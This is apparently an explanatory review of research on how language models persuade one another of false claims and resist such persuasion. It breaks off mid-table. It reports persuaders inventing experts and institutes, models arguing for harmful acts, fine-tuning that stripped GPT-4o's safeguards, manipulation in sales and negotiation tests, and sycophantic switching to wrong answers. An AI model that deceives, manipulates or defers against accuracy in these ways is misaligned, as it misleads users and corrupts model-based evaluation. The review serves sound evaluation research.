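# How large language models persuade and resist persuasion in adversarial dialogue, and why their strategies repeat

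## What is tested when one language model tries to persuade another

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, while leaving them free to refuse. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which counts only successful attempts. Researchers who test persuasion need to count the failures too, so they report the share of all attempts that succeed.

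Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write persuasive text, and reading such text can change their own answers. In an adversarial persuasion test, researchers instruct one model, the persuader, to get another model, the listener, to accept a claim that the listener would not normally accept, often because the claim is false.

Tests between language models examine how easily one model is persuaded and how well the other persuades. Susceptibility matters because models now read much of what other models write, as teammates or as judges of each other's work, and Bozdag and colleagues warn that a judge open to persuasion compromises the evaluation. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that tests between models can run at a large scale and include kinds of persuasion that would be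 hard or unethical to try on people. These tests alone don't show whether a message that persuades a model would also persuade a person.

### One trial, step by step

An invented trial might start with the fact that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. This fact has a subject (the Danube), a relation (flows into) and an object (the Black Sea). The experimenter keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a wrong one, the Adriatic Sea. The result, "The Danube flows into the Adriatic Sea", is a counterfactual claim, a false version of a known fact.

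The experimenter tells the persuader to argue that the Danube flows into the Adriatic Sea, and the persuader writes a paragraph. It might claim that hydrologists have re-surveyed the lower river, and invent an institute in Trieste that now places the river's mouth on the Adriatic coast. The experimenter shows the paragraph to the listener and asks which sea the Danube flows into. The attempt succeeds if the listener answers "the Adriatic Sea" and fails if it gives any other answer, including "the Black Sea".

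Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, ran trials of this kind on 1,919 claims. One claim was that the German poet Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. In one message arguing for this, the persuader posed as a scholar of European cultural history and cited an institute and a journal study.

Over many trials, the persuasion success rate is the share of attempts after which the listener gives the false answer. With *N* claims, where *a*ᵢ is the listener's answer on claim *i* and *o*ᵢ* is the false answer that the persuader argued for:

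$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = o_i^*] \qquad\qquad \text{resistance} = 1 - \text{success rate}$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not, so the sum counts successes. If the experimenter tries ten claims and the listener gives the false answer on four, the success rate is 4/10, or 40%, and the listener's resistance is 60%. Ten claims are far too few to rely on, because the standard error of that 40% is about 15 percentage points. For the same rate over 1,919 claims, it is roughly one point.

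The formula uses only the answer given after the message, so it counts a listener as persuaded even if it would have said "Adriatic" without any prompting. For this reason, tests of opinion usually ask the question both before and after the message. Matching the answers also requires care. When Dementaviciute and colleagues re-ran the test, they scored the share of replies that contain the false answer. Read literally, that rule would count "not the Adriatic but the Black Sea" as a success for the persuader.

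Both figures depend on which two models are paired. A rate of 40% can come from a skilled persuader and a stubborn listener, or from a weak persuader and a listener who is easily swayed. These effects are hardest to separate in self-play, where the same model takes both parts. A new version that was better at both arguing and resisting might show no change. One solution is to pair every persuader with every listener, as Ju and colleagues did in one of their experiments. Another is to use the same listener for all the persuaders, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did.

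High resistance is good here only because the persuader's claims are false. If the listener had said "Adriatic" and the persuader had correctly argued for the Black Sea, holding firm would be a mistake. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) tests both situations in equal numbers. A listener that never changed its answer would score 50%, because it would reject every valid correction along with every false claim. One that always gave way would also score 50%. When the researchers trained models only to resist persuasion, the models came to resist valid corrections too.

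### How a language model writes and answers

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Developers set its parameters by training it to predict text, often hundreds of billions of words or more. Given some text, called the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

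In the Danube trial, the persuader's context contains the instruction and the claim, and the listener's contains the persuader's paragraph and the question. That paragraph makes the listener more likely to answer "Adriatic" without changing its parameters. The same model would probably go back to answering "Black Sea" if asked again without the paragraph. Papers in this field often speak of changing a listener's "belief", which is best read as shorthand for the answer the model gives in a certain context. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, describes an open dispute over whether such systems have beliefs or intentions at all.

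After this first training, a model only continues text, so it might follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with suitable replies. This is called instruction tuning, and it makes the model likely to follow the instructions in its context. In preference training, developers use pairs of replies to the same context, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind more likely than the rejected kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. What the model learns depends on how developers choose the preferred replies, which could be those that are polite, those that are accurate, or those that persuaded a listener.

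Jones and Bergen name three possible origins of persuasive text: examples of persuasion in the original training text, rewards for persuading in later training, and an instruction in the context, such as a request to talk someone into a donation. The adversarial tests discussed here all use an instruction, but how the persuader responds to it depends on its training.

### Single messages, dialogues and what counts as success

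In the Danube trial, as in the experiments of Ju and colleagues, the persuader writes once and never learns what the listener thought. Ju and colleagues call their experiments adversarial dialogues and instruct the persuader to "continue chatting", but each persuader writes one long paragraph per claim, and the listener then answers a question. In a multi-turn dialogue, the listener replies, perhaps with an objection, and the persuader can answer it or change its approach.

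A persuader can gain much more over several rounds than in one. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which used the same small model as the listener throughout, no persuader gained more than 0.23 on average in a single round, measured on the study's own scale. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. Extra turns do not help every persuader equally. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored six-turn debates after each turn, and stronger persuaders kept improving while weaker ones levelled off early.

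Dialogues also let researchers measure persuasion turn by turn. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people held four-turn conversations with GPT-5 and reported their belief before the conversation, at every turn, and afterward. This reveals swings that would be missed by comparing only the first and last reports.

Tests differ just as much in what they count as success. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common set-up, and six of them give an idea of the range:

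| The persuader's task | Length of the exchange | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Convince the listener of a false factual claim | One message | Whether the listener's answer contains the false one |
| Raise support for a claim about a social or political issue | Four messages from the persuader | Change in the listener's rating on a five-point scale |
| Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Five rounds | Change in stated intention |
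| Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Up to ten rounds | Dollars given, out of 100 |
| Make the listener say a secret codeword without noticing | Fifteen rounds | Share of games won |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Up to ten rounds | A judge model's rating of the attempt, from 1 to 5 |

These scores measure different things. In the opinion test, the researchers divide the listener's change by the largest possible change toward the persuader's position, so a listener that moves from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale has moved two of three available points and scores 0.67. The Danube trial records only whether the listener gives the false answer. An intention to eat less meat is weaker evidence of persuasion than actually eating less. In the test with the harmless request, the score depends only on the judge's opinion of how well the persuader argued, not on the listener's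 decision.

A model can argue well without having as much effect on its listener. Most of the ten models that Han and colleagues tested scored above 7 out of 9 for the quality of their conversation, yet even the best averaged below 6 for their effect on the listener. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on people, leaves out studies that measure only properties of the text and not a recipient's response. The same caution makes sense when the recipient is a model. A success rate is useful here because it depends on what the listener did, even if the listener only answered a quiz question.

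### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the other party can inspect. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how the other party makes decisions, and it includes deception, which produces false beliefs. Jones and Bergen don't count coercion as persuasion, because its target cannot realistically refuse.

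Rational persuasion and manipulation are easier to distinguish in theory than in a conversation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts, which can mislead even when every sentence is true.

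Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential view that manipulation is hidden influence, but it also gives counterexamples. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to overlook, yet most people would call them manipulative. Covertness is still a workable test for most of the cases here, because they depend on invented evidence, but it will miss some manipulation.

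The distinction is awkward to apply to the Danube trial, where a strategy that sounds like rational persuasion can produce manipulation. One of the strategies that Ju and colleagues gave their persuaders, "argument quality", calls for logically sound, well-structured reasoning supported by evidence. A strategy's name describes how a message is presented, not whether the listener can check its content. Here the claim is false, so the persuader has to invent or distort its evidence, and the listener in a single-message test can't look up the institute in Trieste. El-Sayed and colleagues include misrepresenting information in their definition of manipulation, so such a message is manipulative by that definition, however reasonable its tone. Dementaviciute and colleagues classify the whole test as a manipulation task.

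### Two meanings of "repetitive"

Ju and colleagues report that when persuaders choose their own strategies, they rely mostly on repetitive ones. "Repetitive" could describe either of two behaviors, which have to be measured differently.

A persuader can repeat itself across conversations or within one. For example, it might argue for ten false claims to ten listeners, posing as a different invented expert each time. The messages differ, but they all use a single strategy. This is strategy concentration, and it shows only when someone labels the messages and counts the labels across many claims. Another persuader might flatter one listener, cite statistics to another and warn a third of missing out, but meet every objection by restating the point it has just made. Finding this repetition within a conversation requires comparing one turn with the next. Han and colleagues noticed it in their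 six-turn debates, where smaller persuaders sometimes came back to similar arguments.

The two habits may have separate causes and need not occur together. They also do harm in different ways. A listener in a long conversation can notice a repeated argument, but a listener that receives only one message cannot see what the persuader wrote to others. Concentration does harm only if the favoured strategy is a poor fit for many of the claims.

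One of the eleven strategies in the study is called the "repetition effect", which adds to the confusion. It means restating a key point in different words within a single message, on the theory that familiar statements seem truer. A persuader that used this strategy for one claim in eleven would not be repetitive in either of the senses above.

The persuaders in Ju and colleagues' study wrote one message per claim, so they had no earlier turn to repeat. The finding comes from counting strategy labels across the 1,919 claims and therefore concerns strategy concentration.

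## Success rates between models, and what a low score means

In June 2025, Ju and colleagues had four language models try to persuade one another of false claims. Three were small models that anyone can download, with seven or eight billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, and Falcon-3-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The fourth was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o. All four came out in 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger models, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The experiment still matters because later researchers reused its task and because it left open whether a persuader with a low score had argued badly or had not really argued at all.

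### Four models against one another

Every model tried to persuade every listener, including itself, which gives sixteen pairings. The false claims came from CounterFact, a dataset that other researchers built in 2022 to study how to edit the facts a model has learned. Ju and colleagues set aside 3,000 claims for training and tested on 1,919 others. In this first experiment, they did not tell the persuaders which strategy to use.

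Even the best persuader had difficulty exceeding a 50% success rate. GPT-4o was by far the hardest model to persuade, and Llama was a poor persuader against most listeners. In self-play, Falcon persuaded itself of the false answer on 68% of claims, Qwen on 44% and Llama on 29%. For GPT-4o, the paper gives separate rates for four groups of topics, which work out to about 19% overall.

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen and Falcon. In the introduction, Qwen is the stronger persuader and Falcon the stronger resister. In the results section, Falcon is the strongest persuader and Qwen resists much better than Falcon, but a paragraph later Qwen has the highest average success across all listeners. Falcon was probably the easier of the two to persuade, since it accepted 68% of its own false arguments in self-play. Self-play may also have made Falcon look more persuasive. If its average success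 rate of roughly 50% includes that 68%, it averaged only about 44% against the other three models. The safest conclusion is that the two persuaded about equally well.

The researchers added two checks to the basic success rate. In the first, they asked the listener the same question in two other wordings to see whether it still gave the false answer. Success fell clearly for every model. Ju and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaders' arguments affected the listener only at the level of surface phrasing. The drop may have a simpler explanation. In the prompts that the paper prints, the persuader's topic is the wording of the test question with the false answer attached, as in "Eugen Roth worked in the city of Paris". If the persuader repeats this phrase, the listener can answer the original question by completing a sentence it has already seen, but it can't do this when the question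 is reworded. Either way, some of the successes depended on the phrasing, whereas a person who had come to believe that Roth worked in Paris would give the same answer to any wording of the question.

The second check tested whether an argument about one fact also damaged the listener's answers about related facts. For example, after an argument that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, the listener might be asked where the Dnieper goes. Such answers mostly stayed correct, though they were slightly unstable when Falcon was the listener. This check comes from research on model editing, where changing a model's parameters to alter one fact can also corrupt related ones. A persuasive paragraph changes no parameters, so the good result is less surprising here.

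Ju and colleagues blamed the low success rates on alignment, the training that developers use to make models honest and harmless. They said Llama's "conservative safety mechanisms" held it back. They may well be right, but they did not count how often a persuader refused or wrote a paragraph that supported the truth. So a persuader with a 29% success rate could have always argued for the false claim and usually failed, or argued for it half the time and succeeded in 58% of those attempts.

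### Fifteen newer models and one listener

Dementaviciute and colleagues did that count in October 2026, when they reran the false-claim task on fifteen models. These ranged from Llama-3.2-3B, with three billion parameters, to Kimi-K2.6, with a trillion, and included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The listener was always GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model that was not among the fifteen.

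The rerun used 120 CounterFact questions. For each one, the persuaders had to write eleven paragraphs, one for each strategy that Ju and colleagues had listed, for a total of 1,320 paragraphs per model. The figures allow comparisons among the fifteen models, but they can't show whether persuaders in general improved between 2025 and 2026, because the rerun did not repeat the sixteen pairings. The order of the models did not depend on any one strategy. Rankings based on a single strategy correlated with the overall ranking at between 0.64 and 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order.

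The more capable models tended to score lower, and their responses help explain why. A persuader can openly decline to argue for something false, or it can write a fluent paragraph arguing for the truth instead, such as that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. A program searching for refusals will miss the second kind of response. Dementaviciute and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini label each paragraph by whether it supported the false claim.

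Claude Fable 5.1 declined in 84% of its paragraphs, counting both kinds. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from the South Korean company LG, declined in only 12%. The share of declines largely determined the ranking of the fifteen models, with those that declined more tending to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.81).

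When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, however, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for the fifteen models. The models that declined most often appeared to be the most persuasive when they did argue.

### Willingness and ability in one number

A success rate on this task mixes two quantities, and it helps to write them apart. Let *d* be the share of attempts in which the persuader declines, *s* its success rate when it does argue for the claim, and *c* the rate at which the listener gives the false answer even after a decline. Then

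$$\text{score} = (1-d)\,s + d\,c \;\approx\; (1-d)\,s$$

where the shorter form treats *c* as zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *d* is about 0.64 and *s* is 0.91, so the score is about 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. Now take an imaginary model that declines as rarely as EXAONE (12%) and succeeds at the median rate of 63% when it tries. Its score is 0.88 × 0.63 = 0.55. It would rank well above GPT-5.6 Sol while being much less successful whenever both of them argued. Claude Fable 5.1 could score no higher than about 0.16 by this formula even if every paragraph in which it did argue had worked.

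Treating *c* as zero is a simplification, because a listener may give the false answer unprompted or mention it while rejecting it. The effect is probably small. If 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections counted as successes for either reason, its score would rise from 0.33 to 0.36.

A larger problem is that *s* may overstate the score a model would get if it never declined. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that score would be 91% only if the claims it corrected were no harder to convince the listener of than the ones it argued for, and they may have been harder. A model has to detect that a claim is false before it can correct it. It is more likely to do so when the claim contradicts a well-known fact, and the listener is also harder to persuade on such facts.

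Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 false claims, 40 about obscure facts and 60 about familiar ones, and that the listener accepts 90% of arguments for the obscure claims and 45% of those for the familiar ones. A persuader that argues for every claim succeeds 36 + 27 = 63 times, a rate of 63%. An equally skilled persuader that declines to argue for the familiar claims succeeds on 36 of the remaining 40, a rate of 90%. A gap like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and the median could therefore appear between two persuaders of equal skill.

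The labelling could widen the gap further. GPT-4.1-mini was the listener and also decided which paragraphs supported the false claim. If it labelled some vague or half-hearted arguments as declines, the remaining paragraphs would be the ones it found convincing.

More capable models also usually persuade better on tasks that models rarely refuse, such as arguing for an opinion, which suggests that at least part of the gap is real. Comparing the models only on claims that all of them had argued for would settle more of the question. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to refuse. OpenAI has done this with its own persuasion tests, as Dementaviciute and colleagues note, but outside researchers usually get only the finished model.

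### Counting attempts instead of successes

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how willing a model is to attempt persuasion, regardless of whether it succeeds. The persuader talks for three rounds with GPT-4o, which plays a user who initially disagrees. One model checks for refusals, and another judges whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade. Each message is therefore classed as an attempt, a refusal, or a reply that neither refuses nor argues for the claim.

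The 600 topics run from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. Every model tried to persuade the user on the harmless topics, but the models differed greatly on the harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 harmful topics, yet it refused every time the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts. Its developer had evidently trained it to refuse to take part in harm, but it was much less reliable at refusing to recommend harm to someone else.

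Some replies neither refuse nor persuade, and this category matters for the false-claim task because it includes corrections. Kowal and colleagues often saw such replies from Qwen3-32B. In one conversation, the model was instructed to argue for deceiving minors online, and it wrote about police officers who pose as teenagers to catch offenders. This reply would count as a failure to persuade but not as a refusal.

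The measurements are reasonably reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and their majority verdict matched the judging model's in 84% of cases. When five models judged the same conversations between GPT-4o and the simulated user, their estimates of how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. Finer grading failed. When the researchers told persuaders to argue at a given strength on a 100-point scale, the judging model could hardly ever identify that strength.

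Two of the persuaders from the 2025 pairings, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, also took this test. Llama refused to argue for some of the conspiracy theories, while GPT-4o refused none. This is some evidence that refusals lowered Llama's success rate in Ju and colleagues' study. However, an invented fact about a poet's workplace is much tamer than a conspiracy theory, and Llama may have treated it differently.

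A model's willingness to persuade can change quickly, even while its abilities stay much the same. After Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training to remove its safeguards, the rate at which it attempted persuasion on harmful topics rose from 48–91%, depending on the kind of harm, to 93–100%. Willingness also changes with new releases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request. A low score that comes from refusals therefore describes one version of a model, as its developer released it.

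### Nine tests, nine rankings

If a score depends this much on willingness, a model's rank should change with what the task requires. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published tests on their fifteen models. They took most of the tests from *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review that sorts 30 automated methods, and kept only those with public code that they could get to work. Six of the nine are the false-claim task and the five other tasks described in the previous section. In the remaining three, the model defends a wrong answer in a debate before two other models, justifies a choice between two arguments, and rewrites a text to make it more persuasive.

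Because the tests use different scales, the researchers compared only the order in which each test placed the models. The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s places in the two rankings. (This *d* is not the share of declines above.) Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

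The average correlation across all pairs of reliable tests was 0.25. With fifteen models, this means a model's places in two tests typically differ by about 5.3 (root mean square), compared with 6.1 if the rankings were random. A model's place in one test is therefore only slightly useful for predicting its place in another. No pair of tests correlated above 0.73, and seven different models came first in at least one of the nine. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another.

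Noise within the tests explains little of the low average correlation between them. The researchers split each test's items into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. The halves agreed for eight of the nine tests, with reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for the average correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different fifteen models might have shown anything from no agreement between tests to a moderate amount.

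The ninth test, the debate, fell short with a reliability of 0.74. Dementaviciute and colleagues had capped each debate message at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which cut off some of the longer arguments. Lifting the cap raised reliability to 0.93 but also reordered the models, and the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. They left this test out of the rest of the analysis. The test about eating less meat was reliable, but it used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the persuaders ranked in somewhat opposite orders with each (−0.30).

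The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models, which nearly every test placed near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five, including the most capable, that they reached through developers' interfaces.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Refusals partly explain why the average correlation was only 0.25. The main analysis scored an open refusal as zero, the same as an argument that had no effect. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the game in which the persuader must get the listener to say a secret codeword, and that explains more than half of the rise. Most of the rest came from the game about a con artist seeking donations, where Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused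 nearly every time.

These figures leave out corrections and other indirect declines, which Dementaviciute and colleagues measured only for the false-claim task. The effect there was much larger: the average correlation between the task's ranking and those of the other tests rose from −0.26 under ordinary scoring to 0.38 when only paragraphs that supported the false claim were scored. This is the study's best evidence that the rankings disagree because models differ in willingness, although it is still unclear whether the models argued for equally hard claims.

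General capability also matters. The researchers gave each model two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions, and combined the results into a single capability score. They then asked how closely each persuasion test's ranking followed it:

| The persuader's task | Type | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Raise support for a social or political claim | Rational persuasion | 0.90 |
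| Justify a choice between two arguments | Rational persuasion | 0.65 |
| Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Rational persuasion | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | Rational persuasion | 0.58 |
| Make the listener say a secret codeword | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational persuasion | 0.50 |
| Obtain a donation as a con artist | Manipulation | −0.04 |
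| Convince the listener of a false claim | Manipulation | −0.57 |

The opinion test ranks the models almost exactly as the capability score does. Some link is expected, since a model that can't follow an argument won't make a good one. But two tests may agree only because more capable models do better on both. Once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicts, the correlation between the opinion test and the meat test dropped from 0.56 to −0.01. The correlation between the false-claim and meat tests rose from −0.11 to 0.39, since capable models' refusals no longer pushed the two rankings apart. The average correlation across all eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

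Agreement among the five tests of rational persuasion was 0.56. The three reliable tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models in four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two in all three manipulative ones. Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute this pattern to models' willingness to do the tasks. In their account, models seldom refuse to argue honestly, so scores on the rational tasks mostly reflect ability, but different models refuse different manipulative tasks, so the rankings change from one task to another.

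The account is plausible, but it rests on only eight tests. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping them, and with that many, one is likely to look good by chance. After they corrected for this, none of the groupings was statistically significant, including the split between rational persuasion and manipulation. The codeword game also fits the account poorly, because its ranking of models follows capability about as closely as the rewriting task's ranking does, despite refusals by one of the most capable models. The classification also involves judgement, since the harmless-request task counts as rational persuasion because of its goal, although its instructions offer the persuader fifteen manipulative strategies.

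*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) provides further evidence that manipulation does not behave as a single trait. The researchers placed six models in several simulated settings, including a negotiation, a sales conversation, a hiring-style committee and a debate against a truthful opponent. When they ranked the models by how much they manipulated when explicitly allowed to, the average correlation between settings was 0.055. The model that shifted its audience most toward falsehoods in the debate misled customers least in the sales conversation.

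With six models, the standard error of any one such correlation is about 0.45, so a single reversal means little. The findings on what made the models manipulate more or less are more useful. In the negotiation, where each side could overstate how much it valued a share of the goods, the main factor was the penalty for overstating. In the sales conversation, it was whether the product had defects to hide. Zaman and colleagues also gave each model an inbox to sort, with a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. Claude was stricter in this task than in the negotiation. It hid almost none of the messages, even with permission to manipulate, but it sometimes overstated its valuation in the negotiation, though usually by less than the other models did.

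In the 2026 rerun, all the figures for the false-claim task come from tests on one listener, GPT-4.1-mini. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated the opinion and harmless-request tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener, and the rankings stayed fairly similar (0.77 and 0.83). They did not repeat the false-claim task, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% is its success rate against GPT-4.1-mini only.

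## What makes a listening model hold or give up its answer

In the Danube trial, the listener has two sources for its answer. Its training text often mentioned the Danube together with the Black Sea, so its parameters make "Black Sea" the likely answer. The persuader's paragraph, in the listener's context, points to the Adriatic. Researchers call the first source stored (or parametric) knowledge and the second contextual knowledge, and they call a clash between the two a knowledge conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write computer code, defines a model's stored knowledge on a question as the answer it gives when prompted with the question alone.

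### How a message competes with stored knowledge

The listener does not retrieve two answers and then pick one. Its parameters and its context both shape a single set of probabilities. One way to write the effect of a message *m* on a question *q* is as a factor *K* that multiplies the odds of the false answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{Adriatic}\mid m,q)}{P(\text{Black Sea}\mid m,q)} = K \times \frac{P(\text{Adriatic}\mid q)}{P(\text{Black Sea}\mid q)}$$

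This equation only defines *K*, but it helps explain why equally good arguments can succeed on one claim and fail on another. Suppose that, before reading anything, the listener gives the Black Sea a probability of 95% and the Adriatic 1%. The message must multiply the odds of the Adriatic against the Black Sea by 95 to make the two answers equally likely. For an obscure river, the listener might give the true answer 30% and the false one 5%, so a factor of 6 is enough.

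A success rate doesn't show much of this, because a message that multiplies the odds by 50 still leaves the answer about the Danube unchanged. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the written version of a keynote lecture, describes a score for how far a message shifts the whole distribution of a model's answers. It pairs this score with semantic entropy, a measure of the model's initial uncertainty. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers ask the same question repeatedly, group the replies by meaning and measure how evenly the replies are spread across the groups. If all ten replies mean the Black Sea, the entropy is zero, while five replies for each sea give the highest value possible with two answers.

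Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how 31 models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact without giving any argument. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked what the capital is. Over 47,299 such prompts, the models gave the true capital only 30% of the time on average. Larger models relied on stored knowledge more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 across six kinds of fact). In 17 of the 31 models, true answers were also clearly more common for countries that people write about often. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this pattern, perhaps because it had seen enough text to learn even the rarer facts well.

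The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models never named a book's author correctly, even when Fouilhé and colleagues asked without any contradiction, so their acceptance of a false author is weak evidence of how easily they give up knowledge. A fair test of resistance has to check first what the listener knows.

A fluent passage sways a model more than a bare statement does. When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with about 120 tokens of supporting text, the false answer became more likely in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The same difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their stored answer 47% of the time. In the other, models followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time. The paper also cites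 a test of GPT-5.2 on questions that depend on stored knowledge, in which accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

The correlation of 0.53 does not settle the effect of size. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded models are, summarizes earlier experiments with the ConflictBank dataset, in which larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones from the same family. The two results could both be right, because the correlation comes from prompts that contain no supporting passage. A larger model remembers more facts, but it may also follow a supporting passage better when given one.

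Training after the first stage doesn't have a consistent effect either. Compared with the versions that had only learned to predict text, Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave the stored answer 13 points less often after further training. Mistral's Ministral-3 models gave it 21 points more often after instruction tuning, but 5 points less often after training for reasoning.

### Belief, deference or completion

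A listener might answer "the Adriatic Sea" for at least three reasons. It may have completed a phrase it had just read. It may have deferred to the speaker, as a person might agree with a boss without being convinced. The third possibility, and the only one that resembles a change of belief, is that it came to treat the claim as true, so that its other answers change to match.

To detect completion, an experimenter can keep the message and change the question. Success rates fell in the pairings that Ju and colleagues tested with a reworded question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the format from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" altered how often Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer by 95 percentage points. They also placed 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false claim, such as that London is in Poland, and the question. In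 Pythia-2.8B, an older model, this raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same filler often made false answers rarer in other model families, so the effect varies by model, but it is a reason to distrust any result that rests on one wording.

A test for deference keeps the argument the same and changes its source. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often trace it to preference training, since people who compare two replies tend to prefer the one that agrees with them.

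Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model answered differently. They showed each model the other's full reasoning in two ways. In the conversational version, a user presented the reasoning in reply to the model's answer. In the judging version, the model saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one. The models adopted the rival answer 56% of the time in conversation and 44% of the time as judges. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B (86% against 56.5%), and only GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge.

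Some of this extra yielding corrected mistakes, but more of it replaced right answers with wrong ones. When a model's first answer was right, it switched to the wrong one 45% of the time in conversation and 31% of the time when judging the answers side by side. When its first answer was wrong, it switched 66% of the time in conversation and 56% as a judge. Judging side by side therefore improved accuracy more, even though models switched less often.

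Two of the study's shorter challenges isolate the effect of phrasing even better, because neither contains any reasoning. One asked the model to assess "the following reasoning" but supplied only a letter, such as C, and it succeeded 24% of the time. The other was the sentence "The answer should be C", which succeeded 84.5% of the time. Both messages propose the same answer, so the 60-point difference must come from the phrasing. The model may be deferring, or it may be treating the sentence as an instruction to output C, which instruction tuning has taught it to obey.

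Stored knowledge still had some influence. When told "The answer should be C", the models gave up 93% of their wrong answers but only 76% of their right ones. That sentence contains no argument, so argument quality can't explain the difference, which probably reflects what the models knew.

A listening model's own earlier answer can also make the model easier or harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used fifteen court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. They asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the opposite side, either in a fresh conversation or as a reply to its decision.

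| Model | Changed its decision: argument in a fresh conversation | Changed its decision: argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
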